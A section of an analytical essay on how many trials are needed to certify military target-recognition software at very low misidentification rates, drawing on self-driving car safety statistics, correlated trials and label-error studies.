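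Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, criticises the way the US Defense Department writes requirements. If a requirement contains only one number, a system exactly at that number is both the worst that should pass and the best that should fail, so the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one add up to 100 per cent. In Truett's example, the requirement is a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, and the system's actual rate is 5 per cent. The system has a 54 per cent chance of passing a 50-trial test that allows two failures, and a 28 per cent chance if the test allows only one. Truett recommends setting two failure rates, so that a system at the lower rate should usually pass and one at the higher rate should usually fail, and then finding a test that separates them.

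An authority testing target recognition might decide that a system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 should almost always fail and one with a rate of 1 in 20,000 should pass four times out of five. The test in the last row of the table just meets this requirement, with about 194,400 trials, six and a half times as many as the zero-failure test.

A test needs more answers the closer the software's true error rate is to the limit it must stay under. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many in *Available Guardrails*, for software that answers only when it is confident enough. They set a limit of 10 per cent on wrong answers and want a good system to have an 80 per cent chance of getting its certificate. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a single certificate requires 179 answers. If the software needs separate certificates for fifty categories, each category requires 450 answers,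 because the small allowed chance of a wrong certificate is shared across all fifty. If the true error rate is 9 per cent instead, each category requires 13,407.

A commander might well also want a separate certificate for each kind of civilian vehicle, since a low error rate over all of them can hide a high rate for ambulances. Suppose an authority requires an error rate of at most one in ten thousand for each of ten kinds, with at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying any of them. Dividing the 5 per cent equally allows a 0.5 per cent chance for each kind, which requires 52,981 error-free trials per kind, or about 530,000 in total.

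A strict test also gives manufacturers a reason to raise the recogniser's threshold until it hardly reports anything. Patel and Jung took thresholds chosen under one set of conditions and used them under another. Those that met even a limit of one wrong detection in a hundred kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A tester should therefore set a minimum detection rate as well as a maximum misidentification rate.

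### Deciding during the test when to stop

A tester who sees one error in 29,956 trials might extend the test to 47,400 trials and pass the system if it makes no more errors. Each test is valid on its own, but using the second as a fallback gives a bad system an extra chance to pass. A recogniser exactly at the required error rate would pass one test or the other about 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. If the tester is also prepared to extend to the two-error and three-error tests, the figure is about 11 per cent.

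Sequential tests solve this by accounting for the repeated looks in the calculation. One version keeps a running score that compares two possible error rates, the required rate of one in ten thousand and a better rate of one in a hundred thousand. The score starts at 1. Each correct classification multiplies it by 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009, because a correct answer is slightly more likely from the better system. Each error divides it by ten, because an error is ten times as likely from the worse system. The system passes if the score ever reaches 20.

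The number 20 comes from the 5 per cent. For a system exactly at the required rate, the gains and losses balance, so its score averages 1. A score that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any time.

With no errors, the score reaches 20 after 33,285 trials, about 11 per cent more than the fixed test needs. Each error adds about 25,600 trials, but a good system can still pass after making one. A recogniser with a tenth of the required error rate will pass eventually, after an average of about 44,700 trials, whereas the fixed zero-failure test would reject it a quarter of the time. One with half the required rate passes about half the time. A tester who expects a system like that can compare the required rate with one in 20,000 instead. The system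 will then pass eventually, but after an average of about 195,000 trials, so proving a small margin still takes many trials. A real test also has to end at some point, and capping the number of trials brings back some risk of rejecting a good system.

Statisticians call a bound "anytime-valid" if it stays valid however often testers check the results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies such bounds to ordinary software. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes three billion error-free runs. An anytime-valid bound requires only a small multiple of that number.

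The score applies only to the version of the recogniser that was tested. If engineers retrain it after an error, the count starts again. Resubmitting also weakens the protection any of these tests gives. If a manufacturer submits ten versions, each exactly at the required rate, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes a test with a 5 per cent consumer's risk. An authority that sees only the successful test report cannot tell that this has happened.

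### What 95 per cent confidence means

"95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in ten thousand" means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. Many readers take it to mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, but the derivation does not give that probability.

A recogniser that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can still have much more than a 5 per cent chance of missing the requirement. Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 recognisers for the 29,956-trial test. A hundred have a true error rate of one in 100,000, and the other 900 are just over the limit of one in 10,000. About 74 of the good ones pass, and so do about 45 of the bad ones, so about 38 per cent of the certified systems miss the requirement. If half of the 1,000 had been good, only about 6 per cent of the certified systems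 would miss it. The probability that a certified system is good enough therefore depends on the share of good systems among those submitted, as well as on the test result.

Misreadings like this persist despite decades of warnings. Hanley (2026), who helped to popularise the rule of three in 1983, says that users of confidence intervals still often misinterpret them, and urges teachers to ask which true values might have produced the observed data (*Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, *The American Statistician*).

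The figure 3/n is an upper limit on how high the error rate could plausibly be, and the true rate may be far lower. Treating it as an estimate of the rate is another common mistake. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a hospital screening programme that had tested about 13,000 newborns for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one in 250,000. Every result had been negative until Smith's daughter Casey tested positive. Her chance of having the disorder depended almost entirely on how often the test gave false alarms, and none of the earlier results had been a false alarm.

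If the test's false-alarm rate was zero, as in the data, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was three in 13,000, her chance of having it was under 2 per cent. Smith and colleagues combined the results with the developers' knowledge of the test, which gave an expected rate of about one in 14,000 and a 5.3 per cent chance that Casey had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy, which made her the first false positive.

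### The objection that bounds mislead decisions

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that people use the upper bound to be cautious, and that this can backfire when the bound goes into a further calculation. For Casey, assuming a high false-alarm rate made the disorder look about a third as likely as it should have, which is not cautious if it leads doctors to delay treatment. They would rather analysts reported everything they know about the rate, including how likely each value is, than a single worst-case figure.

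They also discuss a choice between two contrast agents, the dyes that make organs show up on X-rays. The old one causes a serious reaction in about 15 patients in 10,000. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the upper bound on its rate is 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old agent's known rate. A doctor who chose the agent with the lower figure would not switch until thousands of patients had tried the new one, however promising it was.

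A commander choosing between recognisers could make the same mistake. Suppose the old system is known to misidentify 1.5 civilian vehicles in 10,000, and a new one has made no errors in 10,000 trials. The new system's upper bound is 3 in 10,000, twice the old system's rate, so comparing the two figures makes the old system look better. But if the new system were as bad as the old one, it would have had only a 22 per cent chance of making no errors in the test, so the evidence leans towards the new system.

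The objection is right about choices like these and about predicting whether the next marked vehicle is civilian. It is weaker against using the bound for certification, because an authority deciding how much evidence to demand before civilians bear the risk has good reason to count uncertainty against the system.

The alternative that Winkler and colleagues prefer also has a drawback. When a test contains no errors, the answer depends heavily on the beliefs the analyst starts with. For the new contrast agent, they show that starting beliefs that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance give 95 per cent limits from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. A manufacturer and a critic could honestly report very different error rates from the same error-free test, though both would calculate the same upper confidence bound.

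## The miles-driven argument and its premises

The argument that testing cannot prove very low error rates is best known from self-driving cars. In 2016 the American research organisation RAND published a calculation of how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Showing this for deaths would have required far more driving than any test fleet of the time could do. The same formulas apply to target recognition, but they give much smaller numbers.

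### How many miles would be enough

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, but human drivers cause only about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence about how often the cars would kill people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) asks how many miles would be enough and gives three answers for three different goals.

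"Driving to Safety" assumes a fleet of self-driving cars that never has a fatal crash. It treats each mile as a trial and applies the zero-failure formula derived earlier. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known fleet at the time, would need about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

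A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far it must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent. The precision depends on the number of deaths counted, because a count of x random events typically varies by about √x, giving a relative error of about 1/√x. A 95 per cent interval of ±20 per cent therefore requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

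The last goal was to show that the cars are safer than people, supposing that their true death rate is 20 per cent lower. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the cars' rate, the number of miles is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 per cent. The 0.842 gives the test 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The test then requires about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would require 215 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces the 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer would then fail the test half the time.

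Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so cars that are safer than today's drivers might not be safer than future ones.

They conclude that developers cannot show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars keep deaths and injuries acceptably low. They recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and warn that some uncertainty will remain even then. But this conclusion depends on how rare the failure is. For reported crashes, which are more common, 1.6 million miles without a crash could be enough to demonstrate that a fleet matches the human rate, and the fleet can drive that far in a month.

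Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles comes from a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and that an exact method typically needs only millions. The two results mostly apply to different cases. Young's method is for fleets with at most ten fatal crashes, and Kalra and Paddock's own figure for a fleet with none is also in the millions. Their figure of 11 billion miles is for a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, and such a fleet would cause about a hundred deaths during the test. An exact calculation for that case gives a higher figure, about 13 billion miles.

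Fleet size affects testing time more than the choice of formula does. In a newspaper commentary, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra points out that 10,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But somebody would have to put those cars on public roads before knowing whether they are safe.

### The same argument in 1993

Researchers studying life-critical software had made this argument 23 years earlier. Kalra and Paddock do not cite them, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) connect the two in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

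Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) with systems such as flight control in mind. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also considered repairing the software after each failure and predicting its final reliability from the trend. For six programs from an earlier experiment, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

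Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for some time without failure, the program has an even chance, for that observer, of running just as long again without failure. So an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistical methods to help, because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

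They suggested that one solution is to design the software's surroundings so that such high reliability isn't needed. Their example is guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The required rate for target recognition used here happens to be the same. The guidance limited what engineers could assume, whereas a required rate limits what an authority will accept, but it suggests that cautious regulators once regarded one failure in 10,000 as about the best rate that anyone could justify for software.

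By Butler and Finelli's standards, though, one in 10,000 is a modest requirement. They call a system's reliability low if it fails more than once in 1,000 hours. A recogniser that examines 1,000 civilian vehicles an hour and misidentifies one in 10,000 averages one mistake every ten hours.

### The same questions for target recognition

The table puts Kalra and Paddock's three questions to a misidentification rate of one in ten thousand.

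| What the test must show | Deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | Misidentifications, at 1 per 10,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, from a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 29,956 trials |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | about 960,000 trials |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than a human rate of this size, with 80 per cent power | 11 billion miles | about 1.24 million trials |

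Each number in the right-hand column is about 9,200 times smaller than the number to its left, because the rate is about 9,200 times higher. The last row is hypothetical because nobody has measured how often soldiers misidentify civilians per civilian seen.

The trials also run much faster. At a tenth of a second per image, a computer can classify 30,000 images in 50 minutes and 1.24 million in a day and a half. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, giving the example of a program that receives one input a month in use but runs in a tenth of a second. It would need only about 16 days of testing, even for a one-in-a-billion requirement. They added that somebody must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. At a minute per image, checking 30,000 images takes 500 hours, and checking 1.24 million takes more than 20,000 hours, or about ten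 years of one person's work.

Counting by objects also avoids much wasted driving, since most miles contain nothing that could go badly wrong. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) splits a car's failure rate per kilometre into the number of obstacles per kilometre and the chance that the car's perception fails on each one. Suppose there is one relevant obstacle per 100 kilometres and perception fails on one obstacle in 1,000, or one failure per 100,000 kilometres. Showing that rate takes about 300,000 kilometres of driving without a failure, or about 3,000 obstacles if perception is tested directly and the frequency of obstacles is estimated separately.

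Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count failures per classification in this way. Their hypothetical example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's next move or intervenes. Its log contains 50,000 classifications, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. The rate of unnecessary interventions is one in 25,000, well below one in 10,000. But a test that allows two errors needs about 63,000 trials to show a rate of one in 10,000, so this log would still be too short.

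Even so, a developer with a good archive of labelled images can run tens of thousands of trials. The 275 million miles figure does not prove that adequate testing of a recogniser is impossible, because it was calculated for a different failure rate.

### What raises the number

An error rate of one in ten thousand may not be strict enough. A commander who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any misidentification on a mission that passes 1,000 civilian vehicles needs a rate of about one in 100,000, and showing that takes about 298,000 error-free trials. Standards based on road deaths are stricter still. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) puts the human rate at about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. If a car takes one image every ten metres, and one wrong image can cause a fatal accident, matching that rate means at most one such error in 25 billion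 images, and showing it would take about 75 billion images without such an error.

An authority may also want a separate upper confidence bound for each set of conditions, as it might for each kind of vehicle. If 2 per cent of the trials take place in snow, a recogniser that misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 500 in snow and none in other conditions meets the requirement overall, even though its error rate in snow is twenty times the permitted rate.

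The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Salako and Muhammad's example of a single category is a junction with traffic lights, in a city, in dry daytime weather, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. A car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second leaves that category. A recogniser with only 20 combinations of terrain, season and light would need about 600,000 error-free trials, 30,000 for each. If the authority wants at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying any of the twenty, the total rises to about 1.2 million.

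Good systems would rarely pass such a test. A recogniser with a tenth of the required error rate would average about six errors in 600,000 trials, so it would complete all twenty conditions without an error in only about one of every 400 attempts.

Live trials are much scarcer than images. The Army DEVCOM Analysis Center's *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023) warns that limited testing in Army purchasing worsens the challenges of autonomous vehicles. Mary Cummings, the roboticist who proposed strict certification for weapons, describes a typical live test in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Her team drove cars at 40 miles per hour towards an inflatable dummy a couple of hundred times and found that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. A test of that size can expose a bad system, but 200 runs without an error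 would give an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the error rate, about 150 times the rate required of the recogniser.

A test range that sent one civilian vehicle past the sensor every ten minutes, day and night, would take seven months to complete 30,000 passes and more than 11 years to complete 600,000, nearly as long as Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would need to drive 275 million miles. The range could instead film fifty cars on each pass, but since they would be filmed at the same moment in the same light, they may count as far fewer than fifty independent trials.

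### Five premises

For target recognition, the argument has five premises:

1. The trials are the only evidence about the recogniser's error rate.
2. The trials are independent of one another.
3. The testers notice every error.
4. The trials are representative, with the same mix of objects and conditions as in use.
5. The recogniser stays the same between the test and its use.

If all five premises hold, a tester needs the 29,956 error-free trials, and that number is enough. If there is other good evidence, fewer trials may be enough. If any of the other four premises is false, 29,956 trials will usually be too few, and in some cases no number would be enough.

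Engineers who use the calculation for cars often say that it depends on such assumptions. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) use the rate for New York's taxis, one death or serious injury per 134 million miles, as their benchmark and recommend testing for at least three times that distance. They assume that the testing is representative and that faults are random and independent, and they call the resulting test lengths optimistic. Zhao and colleagues say that the failure rate may not be constant and the miles may not be independent, but they consider these assumptions an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

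Other evidence can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million by starting from strong confidence that the car is safe. Someone has to justify that confidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simpler safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

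Errors are easier to notice with cars than with target recognition, at least when someone dies. A fatal crash leaves a body and a police report, whereas a wrong classification goes unnoticed unless somebody knows the correct answer. A weapon that destroys a vehicle may also destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was carrying. Even with cars, Salako and Muhammad note that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees whether it would otherwise have collided, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened.

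Even a perfectly scored test can take place in the wrong conditions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) questions whether the miles in a test are meaningful, a fair worry if most of them are driven on quiet roads in good weather. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. When they wrote, nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

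*Certified Control* (2021) notes that any change to a self-driving car's code, even a repair, invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles already driven. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

### Cummings's case for learning from cars

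Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* that self-driving cars provide the best available evidence on how AI-enabled weapons will fail. Militaries do not share their systems' problems, but American regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. Self-driving cars also depend on neural networks for vision, which Cummings calls a cornerstone of lethal autonomous weapons.

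She sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four categories. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. A third followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10 per cent came from missed detections and 7 per cent from bad planning. Developers had anticipated only the last two, and the problems behind the other 83 per cent emerged after the cars were on real roads.

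One of her examples is a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet while moving to the kerb. Someone writing a test plan would probably not have thought to include that sequence.

Cummings concludes that developers who test weapons only in simulation may never discover failures of this kind. She wants states to build physical test ranges and agree on detailed test protocols. She opposes a ban as impractical because the same AI has many civilian uses. But she thinks weapons move too fast for people to supervise directly, which makes testing before use more important.

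Cummings's evidence is stronger on the kinds of failure to expect than on how often they happen. The 83 per cent is a share of crashes, so it gives no error rate per mile or per object. She also partly infers the false detections from cars being struck from behind. She notes that this happens in about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes too, so some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason. The data do support her doubt that developers can list the important failures in advance. That doubt mainly challenges the premise that trials are representative, and more trials of the same kind would not resolve it.

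The comparison has limits. Cummings classifies 40 per cent of the crashes as planning problems, in which the car had sensed its surroundings but chose badly or failed to foresee what others would do. A recogniser does not plan, so it has no direct counterpart to these failures, though the weapon around it might. Safety goals also differ. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology also protects its users from the enemy. A state might reasonably accept a higher error rate in a recogniser than in a taxi if the alternative were losing more soldiers, although the civilians who bear the risk may disagree.

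Other differences make weapons harder to test than cars. Developers can put a safety driver in a car and release it in stages. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* describes a common plan in which companies track accidents after release and, if there are too many, restrict where the cars operate until they fix the problem. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that cars in widespread use would learn and become safer more quickly. A weapon, by contrast, may spend years in storage between wars, and when it is used, the enemy will be trying to fool it.

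## Independent trials and correct labels

The zero-failure calculation assumes that the 30,000 error-free classifications are independent and that each was scored against a correct label. But testers often collect images in long sequences, and the people who label them make mistakes. Either problem can make a test much weaker than the number of images suggests.

### Why frames from one flight are not separate trials

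Suppose a drone films a white pickup for four seconds at 25 frames a second. The hundred frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle, in the same light, on the same road. If the recogniser gets the first frame right, it will very probably get the other 99 right, so they add little evidence about how it would classify a different pickup. Different vehicles filmed on one flight still share the weather, altitude and camera settings, and different flights over the same town show the same streets. A recogniser that mistakes wet tarpaulins for camouflage netting might make no errors in a dry week of testing and dozens on the first rainy day.

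The test images are not fully independent in the radar benchmark on which a recogniser scored 99.55 per cent in 2018. The benchmark comes from MSTAR, a collection of military vehicle images that Sandia National Laboratory gathered in the 1990s. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), the training and test images show similar scenes, taken at downward angles only two degrees apart. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews experiments in which removing the background cut one recogniser's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, and another recogniser, trained on background alone, still scored over 40 per cent. The 2,420 test answers therefore depend partly on the same few backgrounds, and many could go wrong together if the background changed.

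### Effective sample size

The correlation r between two trials is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. When errors are rare, r is roughly the chance that the recogniser misclassifies a second frame from a flight, given that it misclassified the first.

If errors come in clusters, the number of errors varies more from one test to the next. For groups of m trials, the variance of that number is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent trials, because each trial is correlated with the m − 1 others in its group. Dividing the total number of trials, n, by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

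effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose a test uses 30,000 frames, 100 from each of 300 flights, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames within each flight. The effective sample size is 30,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 590. If the recogniser makes no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent frames would give.

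| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample size of 30,000 frames | Upper bound after no errors | Most independent trials one flight can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | about 15,100 | 1 in 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 920 | 10 |
| 0.5 | about 590 | 1 in 200 | 2 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

The last column is 1/r, the upper limit on how many independent trials a flight can count as, however many frames it has. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two trials, and a tester would need about 15,000 flights of 100 frames each to support a rate of one in ten thousand.

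For rare errors the formula is only an approximation, because it is based on how much the error count varies, whereas a zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no errors. If all the errors come from a few bad flights, and the recogniser gets half the frames wrong on each, the correlation is about 0.5 and the formula's bound of 1 in 200 is almost exact. If instead half the errors come from flights on which every frame is wrong, and the other half are scattered singly across all flights, the correlation is still about 0.5. But 30,000 frames would probably include some of the scattered errors, so the bound is about 1 in 5,000. The formula gives roughly the worst case for a given correlation.

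Testers cannot tell from an error-free test which pattern applies, or even what r is, because there are no errors to compare. They have to estimate r from other evidence, such as the errors of an earlier version or those that appear when they lower the threshold. Without such evidence, a cautious tester can count flights instead of frames, which amounts to assuming that r is 1. Even that count overstates the number of independent trials if all the flights cover the same town.

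### What a small doubt about independence does

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have the same difficulty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers a protection system that acts only when the reactor needs it and should fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Assessors used this limit for part of the Sizewell B power station in Britain.

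In their model, x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance of getting through n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))^(n−1)

A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 29,956-trial test if the trials are independent. The chance rises to 22 per cent if λ is 0.5 and to 74 per cent if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, a system that succeeds on the first trial never fails afterwards, so its chance of passing is 99.99 per cent however long the test is.

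Because nobody knows λ in advance, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is initially 60 to 83 per cent confident that the system meets the target and allows a 5 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the assessor can justify. At first, the assessor is nearly as confident as someone who assumes the tests are independent. But as error-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero.

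It falls because even a good system with a tiny failure rate would probably have failed at some point in a very long run if the tests were independent. A system with a failure rate slightly above the target rate, but with perfectly correlated results, would still have had a 0.9999 chance of passing every test. The longer the error-free run, the more the evidence favours the correlated system.

In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a system has passed 100,000 tests without a failure, and the assessor had some confidence before testing that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99 per cent bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,100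 times higher. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

The bound of 1 in 10 is a worst case, and for target recognition it is probably too pessimistic. Perfect correlation would mean that a recogniser gets either everything right or everything wrong, which is implausible for one that has classified vehicles in hundreds of different places. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence sometimes does little harm, and that confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults. But they do not think self-driving car software can be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, as does a learned recogniser.

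A few failures can eventually make the assessor more confident. If a system fails occasionally between long runs of success, its results cannot be perfectly correlated, so further successes are stronger evidence. The test described earlier, which allows 12 errors in about 194,400 trials, has another advantage because testers can see whether the errors are scattered or all come from one flight.

Salako and Zhao consider independence a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the system and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Testers can approximate these conditions by using one image per vehicle and spreading the vehicles over many places and days.

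They also mention less welcome reasons why a poor system might pass every test. One is that the check used to grade each answer may be faulty. In target recognition, that check is usually a label.

### Errors that labels create and errors they hide

Testers score each classification against a correct answer, called the ground truth. In most image tests, the ground truth is a label that a person attached after looking at the image.

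Wrong labels add more errors to a recogniser's score the better it is at finding targets. Suppose one label in a thousand is wrong, so about 30 of the 30,000 vehicles labelled civilian in a test are really military. A recogniser at the required rate would misidentify about three of the real civilians. If it also recognised all 30 military vehicles, testers would count those 30 correct answers as errors, for a total of 33. Even a perfect recogniser would score 30 errors and fail. A recogniser that misidentified three civilians but found only 60 per cent of military vehicles would score about 21 errors, because it would recognise only about 18 of the 30.

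Wrong labels can also hide real errors. If a civilian truck has a military label and the recogniser reports it as a target, testers count a correct detection. Annotators and recognisers tend to misidentify the same vehicles. Both may mistake a farm truck carrying a rack of pipes for a rocket launcher. Hidden errors would hardly matter if the two made unrelated mistakes, since only about one misidentification in a thousand would then go unnoticed. If the annotators had given military labels to all three misidentified civilians, the recogniser would have appeared to make no such errors.

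Training can make this worse, especially if the same people label the training and test images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that larger neural networks reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more than smaller ones did. On the images with wrong labels, the larger networks scored better than the smaller ones against the original labels but worse against the corrected labels.

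### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked five people to check each flagged image. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and estimated that about 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, so checking only flagged images probably missed about half the errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled street scenes in the same way, with at least 11 people judging each object.

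Overhead images are closer to what a military recogniser processes. In *COFGA* (Dahan and Diskin, 2018), two teams of aerial imagery analysts marked vehicles in aerial photographs and labelled each one small or large. Experts who checked the work found that about 4.5 per cent of the size labels were wrong, 4.3 per cent of the marked objects were false detections, and the analysts had missed about 6.2 per cent of the vehicles.

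| Image set | Share of labels with the wrong category | Multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.14% | 14 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | at least 0.15% | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | at least 0.54% | 54 |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 2.6% | 260 |
| COFGA (aerial photographs, small or large vehicle) | 4.5% | 450 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | about 12% | 1,200 |

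Even in the cleanest of these sets, wrong labels are more than ten times as common as the errors a target recognition test has to count.

Labels also get less reliable as images get coarser. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) studied labels for storm and fire damage to buildings. After a reviewer had checked each label, a committee still changed 7 per cent of the labels for drone images, 14 per cent for images from crewed aircraft and 21 per cent for satellite images. Most of the original annotators were high-school students. Professional analysts might do better, but their labels would probably also get less reliable with coarser images.

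Published figures for military test sets are scarce. *SULAND v2* (2026) describes an audit of drone and ground-robot images of surface landmines. The audit found so many faults that the auditors relabelled the entire set. Some mines had no label because the annotators had started marking them too late in a video sequence, so label errors, like recognition errors, can occur in consecutive frames.

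An audit can show that labels are good, but it needs as many trials as any other test of a rare error. The audit in *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, found no wrong start or end times in 225 segments, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.7 per cent. Showing that fewer than one label in 10,000 is wrong takes 29,956 checks that find no wrong label, and each check must itself be reliable. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared two separate human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images.

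### Why civilian status is harder to label

An annotator can often identify a vehicle's type by looking more closely, but its role may depend on facts outside the image. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had to decide whether a classifier was right to call a yellow car a taxi, when only its colour suggested that it was one. They identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found that taxis there were the same model and had the same style of number plate. An image of a covered truck usually contains no such clue to what the truck is carrying.

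Splitting a hard labeling question into easier ones helps when the answers are visible in the image. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) got less ambiguous answers by replacing "Is it a pedestrian?" with two questions, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. But no question about an image can reveal a person's intent, and the status of the weapons thief in the ICRC's example depended on intent.

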